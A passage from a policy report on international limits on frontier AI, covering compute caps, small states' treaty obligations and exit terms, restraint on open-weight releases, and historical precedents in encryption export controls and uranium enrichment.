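| No publishing of models above 10²⁴ | High for open-weight developers, low for closed ones | Some; it may be unable to share its national model | None |
| No possession or use of such models | Very high | Very high; it loses its best base models | High; it loses its best free models |
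| Registration of clusters above 16 H100s | Moderate; many sites | Low to moderate; includes university clusters | Low; none if it rents abroad |
| Monitoring and inspection | High; military and commercial secrets at risk | Moderate | Low, unless it hosts large data centres |
| Limits on research | High | Moderate; affects universities | Low |
| No AI chips for non-members | High if it exports chips | Low | Low |
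| No AI products from uncertified states | Moderate; may lose suppliers | High if its base models come from outside | High if its suppliers are outside |

### Promising not to do the impossible

Belfield argued in 2024 that international governance of frontier AI could focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. Most states have none of these companies, so their promise to restrain such companies would not apply to any of their own.

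Money isn't the main obstacle. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, training a model up to their cap takes about 280,000 hours on an H100 chip, which would cost less than $1 million at $3 an hour. But that model would probably be worse than those the state can download for free. Matching the compute used for GPT-5 would cost about $56 million, plus the cost of experiments and failed runs, and a middle-income country could still afford that.

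The people needed are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge compute budget. A country without any of them could spend the $56 million and get little for it.

Kenya almost certainly isn't going to train a frontier model, so it would give up little by promising not to. By itself, the promise would also make the world hardly any safer.

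A signatory would take on some administrative work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that most existing AI prohibitions cover conduct that was already illegal in some form, such as manipulation or harm to children. Bans based on a model's capabilities have no such basis in domestic law, and only a handful of the jurisdictions have them. A compute cap stands in for a capability limit, so most parliaments would probably have to pass a new kind of law for an industry their country lacks. The MIRI draft would also require a domestic agency to enforce the research limits, although the United States and China would pay for the international agency.

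States are more likely to sign when their obligations cost them little. The hypothetical state with ample chips, for example, would have signed if its obligations had cost less than $450 million a year. But if that state wasn't going to train a frontier model anyway, the giver would be guaranteeing access in return for a signature that changes almost nothing.

South Korea is one of the few countries that would give up a real project by promising to stop. Its government wants the winners of its contest for sovereign models to match Chinese open-weight models, and matching them would very likely take more than 10²⁴ operations. Other signatories would also gain more safety from South Korea's promise than from most countries' promises.

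### If progress is fast

A cap could also deprive a country of models that don't exist yet. Suppose frontier AI is worth $3 billion a year to the imaginary state, and that better models would raise this value by 5% a year. Freezing the frontier for five years would cost the state about $0.5 billion a year on average. If better models would instead double the value every two years, the freeze would cost an average of about $6.5 billion a year. Nobody knows which growth rate is closer to the truth, so the obligation cost for a country that depends on AI is very uncertain.

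But a small state often shouldn't count the loss of the next generation of models against signing, because if the United States and China stop training, it loses those models whether it signs or not. Signing causes the loss only if developers outside the agreement keep improving their models and members aren't allowed to use them. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, the next closest country would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up with the frozen frontier. After that, membership could become very expensive for a country that exports software and competes with countries outside the agreement.

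The loss counts in full for the United States and China, because their decision stops the progress. That loss may be the main reason they refuse.

### Why a host's promise matters

A country with no AI developers may still have the machines a developer needs. By the MIRI draft's figures, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could reach the training cap in just over a day, and one with 1,000 could do it in 12 days. The national chat service in the earlier example needs 2,560 B300 chips, equivalent to about 6,400 H100s. If the operator stopped serving users and had suitable network links, those chips could reach the cap in two days and match the compute used for GPT-5 in about four months.

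The promise to let inspectors watch those chips is therefore worth much more than the promise not to train. Supplier countries can't easily do without it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls alone can't verify how a buyer uses chips, detect diversion through third countries or stop a restricted customer from renting the same computing power through the cloud. Suppliers need help with these tasks from the government of the country where the chips are.

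In return for that help, the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would make cloud companies check their customers' identities and report how much compute those customers use, which could drive some of them elsewhere. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes limiting the chips themselves, through an international body that would decide which buyers may receive advanced chips and how many. Suppliers would not need to trust the host as much, but a state that hoped to build a data-centre industry might lose most of it.

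States could also shelter researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. If the largest countries banned that research, a small state with generous visas and plenty of chips could attract a few hundred of them. The draft also covers a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. All three governments would have to prevent the work, even if none considers itself an AI developer.

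A giver should therefore offer more for the signature of a state that hosts many chips than for that of a state with few. Qatar's 2026 agreement with the US Commerce Department allows it to import tens of billions of dollars' worth of American chips, so Qatar could make a very valuable promise without having trained a frontier model.

### What no promise can recover

Signing an agreement would not recall weights that people have already downloaded. Inspectors could find many of the clusters that run Kimi K3 well, but not every copy of the full file, which fits on an ordinary 2-terabyte drive. Smaller models run on a gaming card, which nobody would have to register. Scher and colleagues accept that preventing the use of published weights isn't feasible, and aim instead to prevent large modifications to them.

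Small modifications can still improve a model substantially. Sunbird AI's continued training of Sunflower took about 64 hours of chip time, at most a few percent of the amount that would require approval under the MIRI draft. Together with some instruction tuning, that training doubled the base model's translation score. Someone who wanted to improve a model's hacking skills could try the same approach with different data, although those skills may need more training than a language does.

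An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10²² operations in about a week and the 10²³ cap in about ten weeks. The caps also apply to each training run, and the draft doesn't specify how to count several runs on one model. It restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds, but a real treaty would need a rule for adding runs together.

A fixed amount of compute may also achieve more each year. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years, 10²³ operations would achieve what now takes about 9 × 10²³. The actual gain could be much smaller, because the research limits are meant to slow this trend and the estimate may not apply to further training of existing models.

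People can also get more out of a model without training it. Scher and colleagues warn that new prompting methods could make an old model perform much better on a critical test. Their definition of training doesn't cover prompting, and it would be hard to write an enforceable rule that did.

Trying to ban existing models altogether could make matters worse. Gomes argues that closing access without other forms of governance pushes people towards compressed copies and foreign services that authorities can't easily see. That is a good reason to prefer the MIRI draft's limits on modification to Miotti's ban on possession. At most, an agreement can realistically control large-scale improvement of the models that are already public.

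### Entry and exit

A state must also consider how long its promises will last. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July 2026 workshop paper, Lennart Finke asks when signatories should be able to relax a compute cap or leave the agreement. He assumes that NATO members and China sign, and that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

Finke argues that the right conditions for relaxing the cap depend on the size of this lead. Ideally, the cap would relax once AI had become safe to develop, but that is hard to verify. A simple condition, such as a fixed end date, is easy to verify but has little to do with the danger. If the leading state cares most about safety, a larger lead lets it favour the more accurate condition, while a smaller lead would probably force it to accept one that its rivals could check for themselves.

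A cap might also preserve America's technological lead for a while, because Chinese developers would struggle to match today's best American models without training above it. China might therefore demand access to those models before it signed. For other countries, hosted access to them would become more valuable, because free models would catch up more slowly or not at all. Over a long freeze, America seems likely to lose its lead, which Scher and colleagues list among their draft's drawbacks.

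Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a non-member acquiring enough chips to catch up. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, rather than on the seven-month lead. If every state capable of frontier development signed, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

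The MIRI draft makes leaving much harder. It has no end date and requires 12 months' notice. A non-member that built a data centre in four months could then train models for eight months before the departing state was free to respond. The draft relies on other measures against such a non-member, from sanctions to military strikes on its data centres as a last resort.

Before leaving, a state would also have to hand over or disable all its registered clusters, apparently including any it had bought before joining. The state with the national chat service would lose all 2,560 chips and, as a non-member, would struggle to buy more. It would still have its free weights, but only small clusters to run them on. For a state that only uses AI, this could easily be the most burdensome clause in the treaty.

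The obligations could also change after the state signed. The United States and China could amend the MIRI draft by mutual agreement, while other members could only make recommendations. A country that accepted a limit of 16 H100s might later face a limit of eight, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possible revision.

A small state's negotiator should therefore focus more on the terms of exit than on the training cap. The state could ask to keep the chips it already owned, under continued monitoring, and to leave without penalty if the large powers tightened the rules against its wishes. Finke's five-year term would also limit how long a bad agreement could bind the state.

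## Deciding whether open releases must stop first

For a state with plenty of chips, guaranteed access to a frontier model is worth little while a nearly equal one is free to download. One remedy is for developers to agree, before anyone offers access, to stop publishing their strongest weights or to publish them later. This release restraint would raise the value of access, but nearly every capable developer would have to take part. It would also hurt many of the states that the offer is meant to attract.

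### One publisher is enough

A state that can download any free model will use the best one. If the first developer's model would add *v₁* a year to the state's economy, the second developer's *v₂* and so on, the state's outside option, before the cost of running the model, is

*max(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ)*

Withholding a model affects a state only if that model is the best one available to download, and even then the state can use the second best. On Raschka's December figures, the lag would still have been 93 days if every American developer had withheld its weights. If every Chinese developer had done so instead, the lag would have been at most 177 days because Amazon's Ergo would still have been available.

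The argument for stopping open releases first is that a threat to exclude a state from frontier AI is weak as long as one capable developer keeps releasing its models openly. Whoever offers guaranteed access therefore needs all capable developers to hold back before the offer means much. This is convincing for states with ample chips, but much less so for states that are short of chips and can't rent hosting, because they gain mostly compute from hosted access.

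Developers also become more tempted to release open models as more of their competitors stop. If all but one stopped, the last would have the best free model in the world and would attract the users the others had given up.

An agreement would now need at least these developers:

- **China:** Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Baidu and Alibaba, which still publishes other models although it kept Qwen4-Max closed. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* adds Meituan, whose LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, and MiniMax, which was developing a model with 2.7 trillion.
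- **United States:** Amazon, NVIDIA, Google, OpenAI, Meta and the start-up Reflection AI.
- **France:** Mistral.

Some of these companies now publish only models well below the frontier, but they could change that quickly. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that in August, Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to a closed model. The list will probably grow, since the compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling.

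### A model of who has to wait

Withholding open releases is usually a safety measure meant to slow down attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models when it does this and when it mostly slows down defenders.

A laboratory has a model that is useful for both attack and defence. It can keep the model on its own servers, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. Three groups are affected:

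- **Sophisticated adversaries,** such as state agencies and organised criminals, who can look for another route to the same capability.
- **Opportunistic attackers,** who mostly use whatever is easy to get.
- **Distributed defenders,** such as software maintainers and small security teams.

If the laboratory withholds the weights, adversaries and defenders look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, train on the model's outputs, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a rival's release. Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of success at any moment, independent of the other's. A group that finds substitutes at a rate of *λ* a year has one within *t* years with probability

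*1 − e^(−λt)*

and waits 1/λ years on average. In Commey's baseline, the rate is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 13 and 17 months. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real rates.

Publishing the weights helps only those who wouldn't have had a substitute by then. The expected capability it adds for a group at time *t* is

*usefulness × e^(−λt)*

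At the baseline rates, and assuming equal usefulness to each group, publication adds 0.50 units of capability for defenders after one year and 0.39 for adversaries, so withholding would reduce defenders' capability more than adversaries'. Opportunistic attackers gain almost a full unit from publication, since few of them would have found a substitute.

The comparison reverses if defenders are better than adversaries at finding substitutes. With a rate of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders. The comparison can also reverse if the model is far more useful for attack than for defence.

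To rank the policies, Commey calculates the welfare from each as

*W = ∫ e^(−ρt) (b − H) dt − I*

Here *b* is the yearly benefit from access, *H* is the expected yearly harm, *ρ* is the discount rate, and *I* is a one-time loss, mainly from being unable to recall published weights. Part of the harm is opportunistic misuse, and the rest grows with the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do. A wide release can shrink that gap because many defenders, working on different software and in different languages, find flaws that a few selected defenders would miss.

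In a simplified version where harm is proportional to the gap, publishing beats withholding if adversaries find substitutes faster than

*ρθ ÷ (1 − θ)*

where *θ* compares two amounts. The first is how much worse publishing would be if adversaries could never find a substitute. The second is the total harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. If *θ* is 0.7 and *ρ* is 0.35, the threshold is 0.82 a year. Withholding is then the better policy only if adversaries would need more than about 15 months on average to find a substitute. If *θ* is 1 or more, withholding is better however fast they are, and if it is below zero, publishing is.

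Giving selected defenders a head start helps only if they install their protections before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of *μ* a year and the head start lasts *τ* years, the chance of this is

*μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))*

where *λ* is the adversaries' rate. With the baseline value of 2.5 for *μ*, a six-month head start works 60% of the time and a one-year head start 70%. If defenders are slow (*μ* = 0.5) and adversaries fast (*λ* = 4), a year gives only an 11% chance, and extending it hardly helps.

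Withholding a model from open release delays defenders more than adversaries when the adversaries have better alternatives. In the extreme case, where an adversary already has an equivalent model, withholding deprives defenders of a tool without hindering that adversary, although it may still stop opportunistic attackers.

Commey ran the full model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, withholding in 18% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions. Withholding was best in 8% of cases with a narrower range and in 32% with a wider one. The model is useful for deciding what a government should measure before it asks for restraint, but not for deciding whether restraint is wise.

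It also points to a problem for access bargains, which Commey doesn't discuss. Withholding open models puts the most pressure on states that have no other way to get a strong model. These tend to be poor states with few chips, whose promises add little to safety. A richer state with skilled engineers and an intelligence service might get a substitute anyway, and its promises would add more. An access bargain does reduce one harm of withholding, because defenders in signatory states wouldn't have to wait.

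### Forms of restraint

| Form | Effect on the outside option | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One developer or country holds back | Small, unless nobody else is close | Others keep publishing |
| The United States and China both hold back | Large | Both governments promote open models, and developers elsewhere could catch up |
| Fixed delay after a closed model reaches the same level | Predictable, but only the months beyond the existing lag count | Developers and governments must agree on how to compare models |
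| Release only after safety tests | Small for ordinary uses, larger for hacking and biology | Most models that help a ministry would pass |
| Removal of dangerous knowledge | Close to none for ordinary uses | Partial, and further training may restore the knowledge |

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, shows how little one company can do alone. OpenAI delayed the release for extra testing and trained the model to do harm to see how dangerous it could become. It found that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones and published the weights. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* If OpenAI had not published the weights, states would still have had nearly the same alternative to guaranteed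 access a few weeks later.

### What a fixed delay would add

Under a fixed delay, a developer could publish weights only a set number of months after a closed model first reached the same level. This wouldn't change anything for a model that was already further behind than that:

*extra months = max(0, required delay − existing lag)*

The table applies this to lags of three, six and ten months, the range suggested earlier for valuing an offer. The last column uses the earlier example of a country where each year's advances at the frontier make possible new uses worth $100 million a year.

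| Required delay | Extra months, 3-month lag | Extra months, 6-month lag | Extra months, 10-month lag | Extra value a year, 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 12 months | 9 | 6 | 2 | $50 million |
| 18 months | 15 | 12 | 8 | $100 million |
| 24 months | 21 | 18 | 14 | $150 million |

A state that is close to signing needs far less additional lag. The imaginary state with ample chips would gain $450 million a year from access, before subtracting the cost of its obligations. If that gain comes from a six-month lag and grows in proportion to it, each extra month of lag is worth $75 million a year. The state was $50 million short of signing, so three more weeks of lag would be enough, provided it expected the longer lag to last.

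A slow adopter needs a much longer delay before open release. If a ministry takes 18 months to put a new model to use, a 12-month delay gives it no lead, and a 24-month delay gives it a lead of six months.

The effect would also be delayed, because weights that are already public stay public. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model from about the start of September 2026. Even if every developer had agreed to a 12-month delay in December, free models wouldn't have been 12 months behind until September 2027.

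The hardest part would be deciding when a closed model had reached "the same level". Under a six-month rule, the K3.1 Pro weights would have had to wait until March 2027 on Raschka's index. On AISI's cyber comparison, they could have come out in December, because the matching closed model dates from June. Chinese developers would be unlikely to accept an American agency's tests as the standard, and relying on their own results would allow earlier releases.

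Long delays between announcing a model and releasing its weights have little precedent. Of five releases Commey examined, only GPT-2 in 2019 had a long delay, with OpenAI publishing the largest version 264 days after the announcement. The weights for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day of the announcement, and those for Kimi K3 followed after 11 days.

### Safety tests as a condition

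A bargain would need restraint from developers such as Z.ai, which has helped write rules for conditional release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three zones. Developers publish green models in full, release yellow ones in stages or to approved users, and suspend the release of red ones, which have crossed a line such as giving serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

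Under the framework, the tests have to cover both the model as released and what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights by retraining them. The framework also sets lower limits for open models than for closed ones, because developers of open models can't monitor users or fix faults after release.

Z.ai followed roughly this approach with GLM-5.3 in August. Security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions. Z.ai then opened hosted access more widely and published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. The staged release may have given defenders some time, but the model still became free to everyone.

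A safety condition also has a built-in weakness when many developers publish models. Tse and colleagues recommend judging a release by the risk it adds to what is already available, with only light checks for models well below the frontier. This is reasonable for a single release, but once one developer has published a dangerous model, the next can argue that an equally dangerous one adds almost no risk. Tse and colleagues do warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and ask developers to review the trend.

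The larger problem for an access bargain is that safety tests would let through many of the models that weaken it. A model that tutors well, writes good software and refuses to explain nerve agents should pass, and states that can download it have less reason to accept the bargain. Tests would raise the value of guaranteed access mainly in cyber defence and some biological research, where useful and dangerous skills are hard to separate.

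Governments can at least test a model before its weights are released. UK AISI and CAISI evaluated Kimi K3 in the days between its launch on 16 July and the date Moonshot had announced for releasing the weights. They found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from doing offensive cyber work, but neither institute had the power to stop the release, and Moonshot published the weights on schedule.

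### What Moonshot left out

In October, Moonshot chose a narrower restraint for Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyber-related material from the model's training text and practice tasks while keeping general coding. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights.

Moonshot measured the effect on its own test of finding and exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. Moonshot therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 and released the rest. Skill at hacking probably comes largely from general skill at coding, which Moonshot had good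 commercial reasons to keep.

DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so anyone who wants the strongest free model for hacking can use that one. On this measure, Moonshot's restraint lowered the best free score by 4.8 points instead of 9.5.

The removal may not last either. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences, because retraining can't reactivate a skill that a model never learned. But the evidence they cite is about filtering from the start of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so it probably kept whatever K3 knew about hacking. Users can also give a model the missing information while it works, for instance through a search tool.

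Even so, this was a real sacrifice for a company that competes on benchmark scores, and it shows that a leading developer will give something up to reduce misuse. But it does almost nothing to strengthen an access bargain, because a ministry that wants help with tax forms or medical notes has the same alternative to a deal as before.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

Only a US-Chinese agreement could cover most of the developers on the list. In The Wire China, the researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue that open weights are an unusually promising subject for cooperation. Anyone can download and test an open model, so neither country has to trust the other's reports. Both governments also want open models to thrive, and a disaster caused by one model could turn the public against all open models. Loke and Casper suggest starting with a working group of technical experts,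 which could lead to common standards for high-risk models and perhaps to limits on dangerous capabilities.

A commitment to hold back open releases would be even easier to check than the paper suggests, because publishing weights is a public act. A breach would be obvious within hours, though by then nobody could undo it. It would be harder to detect a developer that quietly gave its weights to friendly governments.

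The shared interest that Loke and Casper describe is in safe open releases, which is a long way from an interest in fewer of them. They also acknowledge that China values open models as a way to blunt American chip controls. Official statements from 2026 point in the same direction:

- **June, United States.** An executive order set up voluntary testing of high-risk frontier models before deployment. According to MacCarthy, the programme apparently leaves out open-weight models.
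- **July, China.** President Xi called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, as quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The chair's statement, which China's foreign ministry published, endorsed responsible international open-source ecosystems.
- **September, both countries.** The two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

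The September agreement doesn't oblige anyone to hold back weights. The next round of talks was due in November. In the middle of that month, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that the governments still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A week later, Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That discussion would be a natural place to raise open weights.

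Parts of the US government have considered acting against open models without China's cooperation. Fortune (2026) reported that in July officials were discussing ways to make these models less appealing. NVIDIA and a group representing smaller technology companies campaigned against restrictions, and MacCarthy thinks this helped to keep open models out of the testing programme. He wants the United States to make safety testing a condition of selling any model there, which would also give it something to trade in talks with China. This requirement could matter to Moonshot, because American cloud companies and their customers are a large market, but it wouldn't stop a ministry in Nairobi from downloading the weights.

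### Objections to restraint

Restraint on open releases gets a state to sign by making refusal worse, so a state can sign and still be worse off than it was before. The state with ample chips gets $2.55 billion a year from a free model without signing anything. If restraint cut that to $2.1 billion, the state would sign and get $2.5 billion after its obligations, $50 million less than it had before. Its government would therefore have good reason to oppose restraint from the start, and China could present itself as the country that kept AI free.

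A giver can reply that it could pay compensation, and that delaying the largest new models would not affect most local projects. But only states that signed would receive compensation, and the policy is intended to impose the loss on those that did not.

Restraint would also concentrate power in the companies with the best closed models. Commey notes that withholding weights protects a laboratory's subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer, so a laboratory may withhold more than is good for society. A company may also release too much, publishing weights to undercut a competitor while others suffer from the misuse. An agreement could limit the profit and power that companies gain from withholding by fixing prices and giving several hosts the right to run each closed model. Without such terms, states would be right to suspect that restraint mainly benefits the companies that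 asked for it.

Restraint might also push AI use out of sight, the risk Gomes sees in closing access. He cites an American case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of controlled NVIDIA chips in under a year, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples concern goods that already existed and that people could get elsewhere. They apply well to a ban on possessing published weights, but less well to weights that a developer never publishes, because users would have no copy to run in secret.

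They could turn to older free models or to a developer outside the agreement, so some displacement is likely. Gomes expects less displacement where people have a monitored and affordable alternative. Guaranteed access could provide that in signatory states, which is the best argument for combining restraint with an access bargain. It is also a reason to begin access before the restraint.

Finally, someone might steal a closed model's weights or train a similar model on its answers. MacCarthy makes the related argument that a ban on dangerous models could work even if copies spread in minutes, because most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or use them through large cloud companies, and governments can regulate both. He compares such a ban to gun laws, which reduce harm although some criminals still get guns.

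The reply works for ordinary companies, which would avoid an illegal model, but it is weaker for governments. A state with its own chips could run stolen weights without going through a cloud company, and foreign courts would have little power over it. One leak of a frontier model could therefore eliminate the value of guaranteed access for the states with the strongest bargaining positions.

On balance, a giver shouldn't wait for a general halt to open releases before making its offer. It can't bring about a halt alone, and neither Washington nor Beijing has endorsed one. It could instead tie the offer's terms to how far free models lag the frontier, adding money while they are close and relying more on access if they fall behind.

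### Signs to watch

An assessor shouldn't raise the value of an offer because developers or governments have promised restraint. These signs would be better evidence that it is real:

- The wait between hosted access and published weights grows from days to months.
- A developer cancels a release that it had already announced, and its competitors don't publish an equivalent within the next few months.
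- The United States and China name the same test and the same limit for open weights, and both apply them to their own companies.
- The lag of the best free model keeps growing through several release cycles on more than one index.

Others would suggest that restraint is failing:

- One developer publishes a model that the others had agreed to hold back.
- Developers justify new releases by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous model.
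- Filtered models score lower on hacking tests, but retrained versions that recover the missing skills appear soon afterwards.
- Hosting companies in countries outside the agreement start selling access to a model whose developer never published it.

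## Checking the estimate against earlier technologies

Suppliers have often tried to withhold or ration a technology that others could also provide. Their position weakened within about ten years in four well-known cases, and within months in one of those, but it has lasted in a fifth, advanced chip lithography. Uranium enrichment is the closest precedent for an access bargain, because the United States supplied reactor fuel to countries that accepted limits on their nuclear programmes.

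### The foreign availability test

American export law has a test for whether a control still makes sense once other countries supply the same thing. Congress legislated on *foreign availability*, as this is called, in 1977, but the main version of the test comes from its *Export Administration Act of 1979*. The act barred the president from controlling goods that were "available without restriction from sources outside the United States" in significant quantities and comparable quality, unless lifting the control would harm national security or foreign policy. Congress repealed the section with the detailed national security test in August 2018, according to Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, but the regulations that apply it were still in force in May 2026.

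Those regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, set four conditions:

- **Available in fact.** The country makes the item or can get it from a third country.
- **Non-US source.** The supplier is outside American jurisdiction.
- **Sufficient quantity.** There is enough of the item to make the control ineffective.
- **Comparable quality.** The item is similar in function, performance, service life and other relevant ways.

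If an item meets all four, the government lifts the control or approves the licence, unless the president overrides the finding. A president who does so must try to negotiate an end to the rival supply with the governments concerned. Restraining the release of open weights would require much the same negotiation.

The test has worked at least once for chipmaking equipment. In July 2014, an industry association told the US government that China already made machines comparable to certain export-controlled American machines that etch patterns into silicon. Officials visited a Chinese manufacturer and a factory using its equipment. They found that the control had become ineffective (Federal Register, 2015), and the Bureau of Industry and Security later made the machines eligible for a licence exception.

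The formal assessment took five months. At that pace, an assessment of a new closed AI model would finish at about the time free models matched that model.

Kimi K3.1 Pro easily meets the first two conditions. Quantity is harder to judge because the weights can be copied without limit, but the compute to run them is limited. Whether the quality is good enough depends on the use. Because the test gives only a yes or no, it works better as a checklist than as a way to price an offer, where a negotiator needs to know how much the remaining difference is worth.

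The government has also avoided the test when the result might be awkward. A presidential order of November 1996, quoted in the U.S. Code, exempted encryption on the grounds that discussing foreign products in public could reveal classified information. The test never applied to military exports. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that officials could bar a military export even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere. Encryption was in the military category until 1996, and Congress added communications satellites to that category in 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* (2010) lists the controls on both among the most disputed in the United States.

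### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of guessing it. In 1992, the US government agreed to streamline export approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. Exporting stronger encryption generally required an individual licence. A personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month, while a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work.

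By then, people were already passing free copies of Philip Zimmermann's email program PGP around the world. Released in 1991, it used far longer keys than the rules allowed. Foreign companies also sold encryption. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. They judged these products comparable to American ones on average, although they could confirm strong encryption in only 167. Americans for Computer Privacy paid for part of the research.

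The controls nevertheless worked for a while. A 1996 government study found that American software still dominated world markets. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* reports that most companies didn't want to pay for separate domestic and export versions, so the rules also weakened products sold at home. Diffie and Landau judge that American policy held back the spread of encryption for 40 of its 50 years. Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, even though strong encryption was free to anyone who looked for it.

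American companies also lost business in other products. The German company Brokat entered Internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had half the European market, though encryption brought in at most 10% of its revenue.

The government then let companies export 56-bit products fairly freely for two years from the start of 1997 if they promised to develop *key recovery*, a way for authorities to obtain the keys. It relaxed the 56-bit rules early, in September 1998, but by then customers wanted 128 bits. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of any key length to non-government users in most countries from January 2000. Programmers could also publish free source code online if they notified the bureau.

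The U.S. government kept some control over sales to foreign governments and over equipment for large communications networks. In 2001, the Department of Commerce still argued that encryption controls could be very effective, because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. That was reasonable for commercial products, but it didn't apply to a program that anyone could copy.

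### Uranium enrichment

Most nuclear reactors need enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium. Until the mid-1970s, the United States did almost all of the enrichment for non-communist countries. A buyer's government first had to sign a cooperation agreement with Washington. The U.S. Department of State's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, from late 1974, describes how this arrangement gave the United States leverage to obtain safeguards against weapons use, even on reactors that Americans hadn't built. Because reactors need regular refuelling, the United States could also enforce the terms later.

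In 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission had more requests for nuclear fuel than it could commit to supply. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the commission had contracts to fuel 273,000 megawatts of nuclear power and requests for another 91,000. Its three plants could fuel about 320,000 megawatts at most, about 44,000 less than the total.

The shortage made the allocation of contracts political. If the commission had strictly followed first come, first served, Western Europe would have received one of the 33 contracts it had requested and Japan 25 of 27. The commission took six contracts from Japan, gave five of them to European countries, and favoured Mexico and Yugoslavia because of earlier American commitments. It offered 45 foreign customers contracts that would take effect only if regulators approved the use of recycled plutonium as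 fuel. President Nixon promised to supply these customers even without that approval, but the United States then stopped signing long-term contracts and waited for private companies to build new plants.

The Soviet Union offered enrichment at slightly lower prices and on more flexible terms than the United States, and two European groups, Urenco and the French-led Eurodif, were planning their own plants. Montange (1986), in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program*, says that the American halt forced foreign governments to build competing plants. That seems too strong, because GAO reported that the European plans were already discouraging utilities from signing American contracts in March 1974. The halt probably sped up a move toward other suppliers that had already begun.

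The American position weakened over about a decade. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) found that the American share of non-communist reactor exports also fell, from 86% in 1970–1973 to under half in 1974–1979. GAO reported that by 1984 the American enrichment plants were running at about 40% of capacity, partly because rivals charged less. The non-communist world had capacity for 41.5 million units of enrichment work in 1985 but needed only about 22 million, and the United States had roughly three-quarters of the surplus.

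Washington responded by cutting prices. In January 1984, it offered a contract with a ten-year ceiling of $135 a unit, which GAO feared might not cover its costs. The government later moved to write off about $4 billion of the $7.5 billion it had invested in enrichment. By 1989, it was charging $117, and GAO reported that Urenco and Eurodif were willing to go lower. The magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* reports that a trade case in the early 1990s largely closed the American market to Russian commercial enrichment, but that the privatised American supplier's market share was still down to 35% by about 1999. The United States is now paying to rebuild the industry, and ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 26* reports a $900 million government contract with the American company Centrus.

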